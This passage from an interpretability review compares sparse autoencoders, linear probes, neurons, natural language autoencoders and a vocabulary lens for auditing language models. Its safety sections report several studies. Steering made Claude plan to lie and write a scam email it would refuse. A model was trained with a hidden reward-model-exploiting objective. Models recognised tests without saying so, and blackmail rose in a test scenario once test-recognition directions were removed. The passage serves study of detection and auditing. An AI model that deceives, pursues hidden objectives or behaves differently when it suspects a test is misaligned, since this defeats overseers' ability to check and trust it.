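Templeton and colleagues looked for safety-relevant latents mainly by writing prompts about a topic and checking which latents were most active. They often kept only latents that fired on every prompt in a set and stayed off on a contrasting set. These are some of the latents they described:

| Dictionary | Safety-relevant latents |
|---|---|
| 1 million | Unsafe code; secrecy; sycophantic praise; openness and honesty |
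| 34 million | Backdoors in code; biological weapons; scam emails; treacherous turns; biding time and hiding strength; influence and manipulation; sarcastic praise |

Deception does seem to be split across several latents here, with separate ones for secrecy, treacherous turns and biding time. The more specialised topics also tend to come from the larger dictionary, as splitting would predict. But these examples were picked because they were interesting, not gathered in a survey, and one broad topic, "influence and manipulation", comes from the largest dictionary.

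Some of these latents are also much broader than their names, so a property that takes many forms can still have a single latent. The backdoor latent, from the largest dictionary, fires on pictures of hidden cameras and jewellery with a concealed USB drive. The researchers found a general harm latent that fires on text about drugs, credit-card theft, slurs, violence and abuse. When a user asked how to make methamphetamine, this latent had the largest estimated effect on the model's prediction of the word "cannot".

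Steering showed that many of these latents affect behaviour. When the researchers clamped the secrecy latent to five times its maximum, Claude planned in its scratchpad to lie to the user. When they clamped the unsafe-code latent to the same multiple, Claude wrote code with a buffer overflow. Clamping the scam-email latent could make it write a scam email it would normally refuse.

Templeton and colleagues warn against reading too much into this. They distinguish between knowing about lies, being capable of lying and actually lying, and say their work does not show that any of the latents are useful for safety. The example texts for the "treacherous turns" latent include a company that changes its behaviour after an acquisition and a prosecutor who breaks a promise once the accused has confessed. A latent like this detects the topic of betrayal, so it could fire even when a model is honestly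 summarising a novel. When the researchers asked Claude about itself, latents for destructive AI and for consciousness became active, but the researchers note that the model might use a latent for harmful AI to explain that it is harmless. An audit based on such latents would therefore have false alarms as well as missed cases.

### Does an audit need a very large dictionary?

A dictionary must be very large to include rare concepts, as the missing London boroughs showed. But people often write about lies, threats and crimes, so by the frequency rule that Templeton and colleagues found, even their dictionary with a million latents should have latents for these broad topics. Particular forms of them are rarer, such as a model deliberately doing badly on a test of its abilities.

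In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues used latents from Gemma Scope dictionaries for Gemma 2 9B as classifiers, and they also found that the width of the dictionary was relatively unimportant. Their probes worked better when the dictionary had more latents active at a time and when the probe could use more latents. An auditor who already knows what to look for therefore has no strong reason to start with the widest dictionary.

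### Harmful intent in Gemma

In the most direct test of a safety property, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind tried to detect harmful intent in users' prompts to the chat version of Gemma 2 9B. They expected a classifier built on a few latents to do well on unfamiliar prompts because it would have less opportunity to learn accidental patterns in the training data.

They trained on 4,046 prompts, with harmful requests from one public collection and harmless ones from another. They added jailbreaks, text meant to make a model comply with requests it would otherwise refuse, to some of the harmful prompts. A prompt still counted as harmful even if the jailbreak worked. They also made some dangerous-looking prompts harmless, for example by asking only how many words the text contained. The final test used 3,850 prompts from other collections and included two jailbreaks and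 two ways of making dangerous-looking prompts harmless, none of which had appeared in training.

| Classifier | Prompts like those in training | New collections and jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|
| Linear probe on all activations | Nearly perfect | Nearly perfect |
| One latent | Could not fit the training data | Worse than the linear probe, though close in some cases |
| About 20 latents | Nearly perfect | Clearly worse than the linear probe |

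Single latents did poorly, which supports the claim that a broad property may lack a latent of its own. The rest of the argument implies that the pieces will be hard to gather, but here five latents were enough to close most of the gap, at least on familiar prompts.

A linear probe trained on the dictionary's reconstruction was also significantly worse at detecting harmful intent on the new prompts than one trained on the original activations. If the dictionary had merely split harmful intent into many latents, the probe should still have detected it, without anyone having to find the pieces. The result suggests that the dictionary had lost some of the relevant information, which no grouping of its latents could recover.

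The text used to train the dictionary accounts for some of the difference. The original dictionaries were trained on ordinary text formatted as user prompts, but not on conversations written by the chat model. Further training on such conversations closed about half of the gap to the linear probe. The dictionaries for Claude 3 Sonnet may have a similar weakness, because their training text contained no chat-formatted data.

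### Is this a fair test of a dictionary?

Sam Marks, who worked on the Anthropic audit described below, objected that sparse classifiers might not generalise better than a linear probe even if they were built from a dictionary that perfectly separated a model's concepts. In his view, the experiment tests whether it helps to base a classifier on a few understandable concepts, and this could fail to help for reasons unrelated to sparse autoencoders.

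Another reader suggested that the model may have its own concept that overlaps almost completely with "harmful intent" but differs from the benchmark's definition. A linear probe would learn the benchmark's definition from the labels, while a good dictionary would find the model's concept and score lower. The model's concept might still be more useful for predicting what the model will do.

Neel Nanda, who co-authored the experiment, replied that a slightly lower score would have been acceptable, but that a large gap implies a failure to find the right concepts. The experiment doesn't show whether the model lacks a concept of harmful intent or the dictionaries are not good enough to find it. The practical result is the same for an auditor, who needs to detect harmful intent either way. Smith and colleagues gave sparse autoencoders a lower priority after this and similar results, but kept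 them as one tool among several.

### Classifiers on 113 datasets

Harmful intent could be an unrepresentative property, so a broader comparison by Kantamneni and colleagues is useful. They collected 113 yes-or-no classification tasks, such as whether a headline made the front page or whether one sentence implies another. For each task they chose the 16 or 128 latents whose average activation differed most between the two classes, then trained a classifier on those latents. They compared these classifiers with five standard methods applied to the model's ordinary activations, including logistic regression, a common kind of linear probe.

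Trying many classifiers and reporting the best test score would favour whichever one did well by chance. To avoid this, the researchers used validation data to choose the best method for each task and scored only that method on the test data. They did this once with the latent-based classifiers among the options and once without. If latents help, adding them should raise the average test score.

With plenty of balanced data, the procedure chose a latent-based classifier for 14 of the 113 tasks, and the average score fell slightly. The researchers then tried training sets as small as two examples and sets in which one class made up only 5% of the data. Adding latents gave no meaningful improvement on average in either case. They also compared a latent-based classifier with logistic regression when some of the training labels were deliberately wrong, and the latent-based classifier again showed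 no advantage.

Latents were also generally worse when the test data differed from the training data. The scores below are AUC, the chance that a classifier ranks a random positive example above a random negative one, so 0.5 is guessing. The English-only "living room" latent scored 0.99 on English sentences and 0.64 on their French translations. An audit that relied on this latent would miss most of the French cases, even though its label, "mentions of living rooms", was reasonable and the concept is not abstract.

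A weak baseline can make latents look better than they are. Latent-based classifiers that read only the last token beat the baselines on 2.2% of tasks. When the researchers took each latent's maximum over the whole text, the figure rose to 19.6% on a sample of 60 tasks. It fell to 8.7% once they gave the baselines a good way to use the whole text too. *takeaways from our recent work on sae probing* describes a repeated pattern in which promising results for latents disappeared each time the team found a stronger baseline.

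However, one of their latents, from a dictionary of a million, is good evidence that a broad property can keep its latent in a large dictionary. It fires on ungrammatical text, which takes at least as many forms as deception. Its AUC was only 0.76 on a standard set of sentences labelled for grammar, but many of the apparent errors were mistakes in the labels. Three language models voted on 1,000 of the sentences and disagreed with the original labels on 25%. On those sentences, the single latent was more accurate than a classifier using 128 latents, which did much better than logistic regression, probably because the dictionary was trained without the faulty labels.

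### Why each piece looks weaker than the whole

Splitting can also make a latent seem unimportant when researchers examine it alone. Liu and Deng (2026), in *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, score latents using only the weights of the model and the dictionary. One test measures how a latent's decoder direction would affect attention in the next layer. A latent passes if, in at least one attention head, its ten strongest targets would receive more than 95% of its attention. About 54% of latents pass for Gemma 2 9B, but only 10% for Llama 3.1 8B, whose dictionaries are twice as wide.

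They suggest splitting as one explanation. Suppose that a single latent with direction $x$ has an attention score of $s$ for some target. A wider dictionary might replace it with two latents whose directions add up to $x$:

$$x = \alpha x + (1-\alpha)x.$$

Examined separately, the two latents have scores of $\alpha s$ and $(1-\alpha)s$. Attention depends exponentially on these scores, so splitting a score can greatly reduce the attention each latent produces. If 1,000 other targets each have a score of 0, a target with a score of 6 gets 29% of the attention, while one with a score of 3 gets 2%. Both latents could therefore fail the test even though together they do what the original latent did.

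This is a hypothesis rather than a measurement, and the algebra omits a step. Liu and Deng's test normalises each direction first, so $x$ and $\alpha x$ would get the same score. Some dilution remains if the pieces point in different directions. With $n$ equal, perpendicular pieces, each has a cosine similarity of $1/\sqrt{n}$ with $x$. If the attention head responds only to $x$, each piece gets 0.71 of the original score with two pieces and 0.32 with ten. Liu and Deng also point out that each latent has more competitors in a wider dictionary, which makes the test harder to pass even without splitting.

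The same problem could affect ablation. If ten latents each contribute a little to a refusal, removing any one of them may change almost nothing, and a researcher might conclude that none of them matters. Removing suspected pieces together, as well as one at a time, can help avoid this mistake.

### Steering against simpler methods

An auditor may also want to change a property, for example to see how a model behaves when it is more honest. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared ways of doing this on two Gemma 2 models. The researchers took 500 concepts for each of four layers from the labels of Gemma Scope latents. For each concept, a language model wrote 72 responses that contained it, and the researchers added 72 ordinary responses as contrasts. They trained the methods that need labelled examples on this small set. For the autoencoder, they used the latent with that label.

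A judge model gave each steered response a score of 0, 1 or 2 for including the concept, for following the user's instruction and for fluency. The overall score is the harmonic mean,

$$\frac{3}{1/c + 1/i + 1/f},$$

where $c$, $i$ and $f$ are the three scores. A response that scores 2, 2 and 1 gets 1.5, and a single zero makes the whole score zero. Steering too hard therefore gains nothing if the text becomes nonsense.

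Asking the model to include the concept worked best, followed by fine-tuning. In a separate test of detecting concepts, methods such as the difference between average activations did best. Latents were not competitive on either test. The concepts came from the latents' own labels, which favours the dictionary only if those labels are accurate. A latent for "under someone's belt" with the label "belt" would fail a test about belts even if its direction worked perfectly. The result therefore applies to latents together with their published labels, which is how most people use them.

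Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, show how much the labels matter. They replaced the automatic labels with tags that users had given to posts on the Stack Exchange question-and-answer forums. For each latent, they calculated the share of a post's tokens on which it fired and found the tag that this share predicted best. They dropped rare tags and latents unlikely to affect the output, kept the 50 best matches, and tuned the steering strength for each latent. With these changes, steering with latents worked almost as well as LoRA, a lightweight form of fine-tuning, but less well than prompting.

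This is an improvement, but Jørgensen and Hansen chose the concepts that their dictionaries represented well. An auditor starts with a concept, which the dictionary may not represent well. The results show that some latents steer well and that poor labels had hidden this, but they don't show that a latent for "deception" would be among them.

A small comparison by Templeton and colleagues does favour latents. For a few concepts, they took the positive and negative examples they had used to find a latent and computed a direction from the difference in activations. They couldn't interpret any of these directions from the texts that activated them most, and most failed to steer Claude as expected. Accidental differences between a handful of examples can dominate such a direction, whereas a dictionary learns its directions from a huge amount of text. The dictionary's advantage probably shrinks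 with more examples, and *AxBench* used 144 per concept.

### Latents as leads in an audit

In an audit, a latent can be useful without being a reliable detector, because one informative activation may be enough to suggest what to check next. In a 2024 example, Templeton and colleagues asked Claude to forget a word. Claude said it had, although a transformer can't forget a word that is still in its context. Among the latents active just before the answer was one for internal conflicts and dilemmas. When the researchers clamped it to twice its maximum, Claude revealed the word and explained that it couldn't forget it. Clamping a latent for openness and honesty also produced a truthful answer. The researchers didn't need to find a complete "deception" latent, though they already knew that the original answer was false.

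Anthropic's 2025 auditing game was a harder test, in which teams looked for a hidden objective that other researchers had trained into a model. Methods based on sparse autoencoders initially looked like the best available, according to Marks, but searching the training data by meaning later turned out to work well too. The latents still helped, but the game is now weaker evidence that auditors need them. Latents may be more valuable when the training data is unavailable or too large to search.

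Simple methods have also done well on a production model. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, a December 2025 talk, Nanda cites Anthropic's study of evaluation awareness (a model's recognition that it is being tested) in Claude Sonnet, where simple activation steering was more effective than complex methods. Nanda's team has since moved from trying to understand models completely to methods they can test on concrete safety tasks.

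Latents have also exposed faults in datasets. In the harmful-intent experiment, they revealed that the harmful and harmless prompts differed in formatting, such as whether they ended in brackets, and the team removed these differences before comparing methods. Kantamneni and colleagues found a latent that distinguished human text from ChatGPT's with an AUC of 0.82, but it fired mainly on punctuation, and the AI-written texts in that dataset were more likely to end with a full stop. The researchers could also have found this with logistic regression, by checking which tokens in other text most activated the classifier. Latents are more convenient for this because public labels for them already exist, and they can reveal several separate patterns at once.

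### Grouping the pieces

If a property has split into a manageable number of latents, an auditor can treat them as one detector. The harmful-intent results suggest that the number may be manageable. The first-letter results in Gemma 2 2B are less encouraging, because in one dictionary it took 26 extra latents per letter to recover half of the tokens lost to absorption.

Each additional latent also adds false alarms. Suppose that 100 of 10,000 prompts are harmful, and every latent fires wrongly on five harmless ones. A latent for a common form of harm might catch 40 harmful prompts, while a latent for a rare form might catch just one. Recall keeps rising but precision falls as the auditor adds latents for rarer forms of harm, which may be the forms that matter most.

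Finding the members is a separate problem. With labelled examples, a sparse probe can choose them, but a linear probe on the full activations usually works better. Without labels, an auditor could group latents that fire together, as Bhalla and colleagues did for manifolds, but if a form of deception is rare, the auditor will have few chances to see its latents fire together.

A person can also choose the group of latents by reading their labels. Marks and others did this with a classifier that predicted professions partly from gender, much like those in the tests of spurious correlation removal. Switching off the gender latents reduced the classifier's reliance on gender without any data that separated gender from profession. Deleting gendered words from the text also worked well, so the task was easier than it had seemed. A similar shortcut is unlikely to work for deception, which individual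 words rarely reveal. Choosing latents by label also depends on finding all the important pieces, and a person could leave a gender latent on because its label was misleading.

### Using a smaller dictionary as a summary

If wide dictionaries split broad properties, a narrower one might keep them whole. This follows from Bricken and colleagues' suggestion that small dictionaries summarise larger ones, and the secrecy and unsafe-code latents from the 1-million dictionary for Claude 3 Sonnet seem to fit it. But narrow dictionaries also mix correlated features in the same latent, an effect called hedging. A single latent might combine deception with fiction or crime, because the three often occur together in text.

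The classifier results give little reason to expect a large benefit from choosing a narrow dictionary, since width made so little difference on the 113 datasets. Peng and colleagues also found broad latents that returned in large dictionaries when more latents could be active, so trying dictionaries with a higher L0 seems more promising. It could still be useful to start a search in a small dictionary, then look for similar directions in a larger one that has separate latents for backdoors or biological weapons.

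### Probes for known concepts, dictionaries for unknown ones

Once an auditor knows the concept and has good examples of it, a linear probe is the better detector. It takes little compute and doesn't depend on how a dictionary has divided the concept, and it detected harmful intent almost perfectly, even with unfamiliar jailbreaks. Smith and colleagues expect such probes to be useful for low-compute monitoring of the most capable models.

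Good examples are harder to get for some kinds of deception. Marks gives the example of a model that might be telling users either what it believes or what they believe. When the users are right, both produce the same answer, so a probe can't learn the difference from labels that only mark whether answers are correct. Marks expects interpretability to be most valuable in cases like this, where no available data isolates the behaviour. Another researcher replied that it should usually be possible to create the data with as much effort as people put into interpretability. This is probably true for some behaviours, for example by testing the model on questions where the user holds a known false belief, but it is harder when the model might recognise the test.

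Dictionaries are more useful before anyone knows what to look for, when it matters less that a latent fails to fire on many cases. If a model behaves deceptively in 50 transcripts and a relevant latent has an independent 20% chance of firing on each, the chance that it never fires is $0.8^{50}$, or about one in 70,000. A monitor using the same latent would miss about 80% of the cases. Splitting could even help, since "biding time and hiding strength" gives an investigator a more specific lead than "deception" would.

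But missed cases are often not independent. The "living room" latent did not activate on any French example, and a latent learned from ordinary web text might miss every instance of a form of deception found only in conversations with a chatbot. More transcripts of the same kind would not help. An auditor would need a dictionary trained on conversations like those under investigation. The auditor could check that dictionary on a related behaviour that is easier to label, by comparing probes on its reconstructions with probes on the original activations.

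## Can a model's concepts be named without a sparse dictionary?

Naming concepts with a sparse autoencoder requires choosing its width, and that choice affects what the latents stand for. In 2026, researchers developed three alternatives. One returns to using the model's own neurons, another trains a language model to describe activations in sentences, and the third finds a direction for each word in the model's vocabulary.

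### The case against superposition

Researchers began training dictionaries in large part because of polysemantic neurons. In October 2026, Cammarata, a researcher at the interpretability company Goodfire, argued that superposition was the wrong explanation for these neurons. Much of the argument concerns InceptionV1, an image classifier that early interpretability researchers studied closely. In 2019, Cammarata and Chris Olah found a circuit in it where a car feature seemed to spread over a set of unrelated dog neurons. They thought the network was storing the car feature there for later neurons to read back out. Cammarata has since re-examined the circuit and found that nothing reads that combination of neurons. Cammarata also knows of no other published circuit in which a feature is stored across unrelated neurons and then read back out.

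The last layer of InceptionV1 had almost no interpretable neurons. Cammarata attributes this to the architecture, because 99–100% of the neurons in that layer are easy to interpret in a version with a better design but the same size and training data. Cammarata also trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. In the small ones, one neuron covered many kinds of car, not the unrelated things that would be expected if small networks relied on superposition. Larger networks had neurons for specific cars instead, so neurons also split, but as the model grows rather than as a dictionary grows.

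The evidence from language models is more preliminary. In audits of Qwen3-32B, Cammarata estimates that about 90% of neuron *poles* have one main job, 7% have two related jobs, and 2–4% are not yet understood. A pole is one sign of a neuron's activation, which can be negative or positive. "One main job" is a fairly generous category. One neuron started out detecting the letters "iy", later picked up "diy", and eventually fired on the full phrase "do it yourself", where the two letters are never adjacent. Cammarata calls this *recursive generalization* and doesn't count it as an arbitrary mixture. The percentages also depend on how many weak activations are included and what counts as a single job.

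### How Goodfire describes a neuron

Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, studied neurons more systematically in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. This is a mixture-of-experts model, in which each layer has many small MLPs, called experts, and a router sends each token to a few of them. Each neuron $i$ adds its activation $a_i$ times a fixed vector $w_i$ to the residual stream, so together they contribute

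$$\sum_i a_i(x)\,w_i.$$

An autoencoder's reconstruction has the same form, but here the model's own training has set the directions and its developers have fixed their number.

For each token, the researchers first kept the 320 most active of the 4,096 neurons in the chosen experts at each layer and set the rest to zero. This removed 92.2% of the activations but raised the model's loss by only 2.9%. They therefore concentrated on strong activations, those above a neuron's 97th percentile or below its 3rd.

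They then sorted each neuron's uses by tracing which earlier neurons drive its activation and how its output affects later neurons, and clustering these small circuits into *modes*. Two texts that look unrelated can belong to the same mode if the neuron plays the same role in both. Most neurons had either a single mode or one mode that accounted for nearly all of the causal effect. For example, a neuron for Colorado also has a rare mode for tornadoes.

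Finally, AI agents experimented on each neuron and wrote a description, which the researchers tested in several ways:

| What a model does with the description | Result |
|---|---|
| Predicts whether the neuron fires in a passage | 95% accuracy against random text |
| Simulates the neuron's strong activations, which then replace the real ones | Repairs 73% of the repairable damage from ablating the neuron |
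| Writes text to activate the neuron | Stronger activations than any in 10 billion tokens of ordinary text |

The first result is the least impressive because a rough label would be enough for it. The others need a more precise description, but they mostly concern strong activations, where latents are also easiest to interpret.

Labels that describe only what activates a neuron can miss what it does. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) describes a neuron in Llama 3.1 8B that adds "John" both in text about the password cracker John the Ripper and in text about the author of the fourth Gospel. An automated description of its activating texts doesn't mention John. The neuron has one function if judged by its output, but two if judged by its inputs. Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or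 fewer of the cases they sampled.

*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* also tested neurons on safety tasks. Neurons generally detected harmful text better than keyword search, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Steering models with neurons worked about as well as steering with trained methods.

### How many neurons does one token need?

Readable neurons are less useful if a person has to read thousands of them to understand one token. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, November 2026) measured how many neurons 23 open models need on each token if each model's loss may rise by 2.9%. From the smallest to the largest Gemma 3 model, the share of neurons needed falls from 37.9% to 21.5%, but the number rises from about 14,000 to 286,000. The largest model has 62 layers, so it needs about 4,600 neurons per layer, while an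 autoencoder for one layer often has fewer than 200 active latents. The comparison is rough because the autoencoder also leaves part of the activation unexplained.

The number of neurons involved may be much smaller for a particular behaviour. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that MLP neurons are as sparse a basis as latents, and used this to trace circuits of neurons. But Shone and Dunlap usually had to change many neurons to make a model get a fact wrong, although most of those neurons stood for something related to the fact.

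The Goodfire figures also leave out a shared expert that processes every token. When inneratom-ai included it, Goodfire's rule kept about 18% of the active neurons instead of 7.8%, though ranking all the neurons together reduced this to 12%. Some of the neurons' apparent selectivity may come from the router, because a neuron looks more selective if it receives only similar tokens. In two other mixture-of-experts models, neurons looked almost as selective when a simple clustering algorithm sorted the tokens instead of the router. Nobody has yet run this check on the model Goodfire studied, where routing depends much less on what the token is.

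Even if a model's neurons were clean, its residual stream could still use superposition, and Linsefors sees a much greater need for compression there. Many published dictionaries, including those for Claude 3 Sonnet, describe the residual stream rather than the neurons.

Using neurons removes the choice of dictionary width, but a researcher still has to make similar choices about which activations are too weak to count and when two uses of a neuron differ enough to be separate modes. The researcher also can't choose a finer set of neurons, so if a model has one neuron for all cars, any finer distinction has to come from that neuron's modes or from several neurons together.

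### Describing an activation in sentences

Neurons and latents both need labels, whereas a *natural language autoencoder* (NLA) produces text directly. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, build one from two copies of the language model they want to study. The first copy, the *verbalizer*, receives an activation vector $h$ in place of a word and writes an explanation $z$ of up to about 500 tokens. The second, the *reconstructor*, reads only the explanation and tries to rebuild the vector. Training minimises the average of

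$$\lVert h - R(z) \rVert^2,$$

where $R(z)$ is the rebuilt vector. The reconstructor learns by ordinary regression. The verbalizer learns by reinforcement learning, with a higher reward for explanations that lead to a smaller error.

An untrained verbalizer writes nonsense because it has never received an activation as input. The researchers therefore start by training both copies on summaries in which Claude Opus 4.5 lists what a language model would probably be "thinking about" at the end of a piece of text. After this stage, the NLA explains 30–40% of the variance in the activations, and reinforcement learning raises that to 60–80%.

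The reconstruction objective doesn't require the text to be true, or even readable. In early experiments without the summaries, some runs produced garbled text while their reconstructions improved. The final versions showed little sign of a hidden code, since paraphrasing an explanation, shuffling its points or translating it into French made reconstruction only slightly worse. On five tests where the researchers knew what the activations should contain, explanations also became more informative during training. Some gains were small, such as a rise from 83% to 86% on one test for Claude Opus 4.6.

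### The audit of Claude Opus 4.6

Anthropic used NLAs to investigate odd behaviour in Opus 4.6 before releasing it. Early versions sometimes answered English prompts in another language. In one case the model answered in Russian, and the explanations referred to Russian before the prompt reached "vodka", the most obvious cue. The model still answered in Russian when the researchers changed "vodka" to "champagne". The researchers suspected faulty training data and found examples in which the prompt had been translated into English but the answer was still in the original language.

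In another case, the researchers rigged a tool to return 492 for a calculation whose correct answer was 491. Opus 4.6 reported 491 without mentioning the conflict. The NLA's explanations suggested that the model had worked out the answer before calling the tool. To check this, the researchers traced the influence of latents from a sparse dictionary. A latent for "ends in 91" outweighed one for "ends in 92", which helped confirm the NLA-based hypothesis.

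The researchers also looked for evaluation awareness that the model did not express. They took NLA explanations at 50 random tokens in each response and flagged the response if any explanation referred to a test. They flagged 4% of ordinary coding sessions, which amounted to two conversations, both about designing evaluations. The rate exceeded 5% on 10 of 16 evaluations, and in seven of those the model never mentioned being tested. It tended to fall when the researchers made the prompts more realistic. The percentages don't measure how strongly the model suspects a test. In a blackmail scenario, the model openly mentioned being tested in more responses than the researchers flagged using the NLA.

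They then returned to the model from Anthropic's auditing game, whose hidden objective was to exploit supposed biases in the reward models used to train chatbots. AI auditors with an NLA could discover this objective without access to the training data. Sparse autoencoders did not reliably help. They had latents for individual habits, such as adding chocolate to recipes, but none for reward-model bias itself. The researchers had trained both tools only on generic text.

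This is an advantage for an auditor, but weaker evidence about what the activations contain. The NLA started as a copy of the model under investigation, so its weights already held some knowledge of the biases. The verbalizer might detect a chocolate recipe in the activation and supply the related bias from its weights. Starting the NLA from a version of the model without the hidden objective would help show whether the bias came from the activation or from the NLA's weights.

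### When the explanation goes beyond the activation

NLA explanations often contain false details. For example, one explanation falsely described a text about Korean historical records as mentioning the *Joseon Wangjo Sillok*. Such errors survive partly because of how the verbalizer is rewarded. If a false but closely related title leads the reconstructor to nearly the same vector as a true statement would, including it barely lowers the reward.

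Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that broad claims about a text's theme were more reliable than specific ones, and that claims repeated at several nearby tokens were more likely to be true. Deleting true claims from an explanation also hurt reconstruction more than deleting false ones, although the difference was too noisy to use for checking individual claims. These tests all used claims that can be checked against the input text. Auditors care most about what the model suspects or intends, and there is no similar reference for checking claims about that.

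Editing an explanation gives some causal evidence. In one experiment, a system prompt rewarded Opus 4.6 for even numbers while the user asked for an odd one. The researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the explanation, converted both versions into vectors, and added the difference between them to the model's activations. The model then gave odd numbers much more often, although the edit did not mention odd numbers. But the setup was fragile, and the behaviour did not seem to replicate through Anthropic's public interface.

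An NLA has no dictionary width, and its text can be as broad or as specific as the verbalizer makes it. But without a dictionary, it also has no fixed units to count, compare between runs or remove one at a time. Writing 500 tokens about each activation also takes so much compute that it becomes impractical for transcripts longer than about 10,000 tokens.

### A direction for every word

Another Anthropic method avoids generated text. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, ask how a small change to an activation would affect the words that the model says now or later. For each layer $\ell$, they compute

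$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right],$$

where $h_{\ell,t}$ is the activation at token $t$ and $h_{\text{final},t'}$ is the final-layer activation at the same token or a later one. They average over token positions and 1,000 texts, so an effect that occurs in only one context mostly disappears. Multiplying by $W_U$, the matrix that turns final activations into scores for words, gives one direction for each token in the vocabulary. They call this the *Jacobian lens*. VocabProj uses a similar calculation but leaves out $J_\ell$, which makes it less reliable in earlier layers.

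When Claude Sonnet 4.5 is given a prompt about the number of legs on "the animal that spins webs", the lens shows "spider" in the model's middle layers, though the word appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. Replacing the "spider" direction with the "ant" direction changed the model's answer from 8 to 6. Swaps like this worked on 70% of 50 two-step questions.

About 25 of these directions are active at a time, and they account for at most 10% of the variance in the activations. To find out whether they matter more than the rest, the researchers derived vectors for concepts without using the lens and split each one into a part that a few lens directions could rebuild and a remainder. They then swapped concepts using each part:

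| What they swapped | New concept reaches the top five answers when the model names its choice | Two-step answer changes to match |
|---|---|---|
| Lens directions themselves | 88% | 60% |
| The part that lens directions rebuild | 59% | 61% |
| The remainder | 5% | 28% |

The remainder holds more than 80% of each vector's variance but has much less effect. The researchers compare the small set of influential directions to the *global workspace* proposed in neuroscience, through which the brain makes a few items available to many processes at once.

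The model uses these directions for only some tasks. After reading a Spanish passage, it named Gabriel García Márquez as a famous author in that language. When the researchers swapped the "Spanish" direction for the "French" one, it named Victor Hugo, but it still wrote fluent Spanish when asked to continue the passage. When a text had a fixed line width, the model broke lines at about the right place, but numbers appeared in the lens only when a question required the count. The model can therefore use a concept without its name appearing in the lens, and the researchers warn that a well-practised form of misbehaviour might not appear either.

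In an audit, the lens can still expose things that a model leaves out of its answers. In the blackmail scenario, the lens returned "fake" and "fictional" at positions early in the prompt. When the researchers removed these and related directions, the share of responses in which Sonnet 4.5 said it was being tested fell from 71% to 3%, and blackmail attempts rose from 0 to 13 out of 180. In the model with the hidden objective, the lens returned "reward" and "bias" even before the model answered "What is 17 times 23?", and it returned neither word in an ordinary version of the model. But most of the other words at that point were unremarkable, such as "chat" and "assistant", and the researchers already knew which two to look for.

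The lens uses the tokens in the model's vocabulary as names, so there is no dictionary width to choose, but the vocabulary was not designed as a list of concepts. "Golden Gate Bridge" is more than one token, so the basic lens has no single direction for it and may show "Golden" or "bridge" instead. A broad concept can also appear as many narrow words. After a model had read a few animals from a list of 80, nearly the whole list appeared in the lens, including animals it had not reached yet. The researchers interpret this as the model representing the category through its members, so "whale" in the lens may mean only that the topic is animals.
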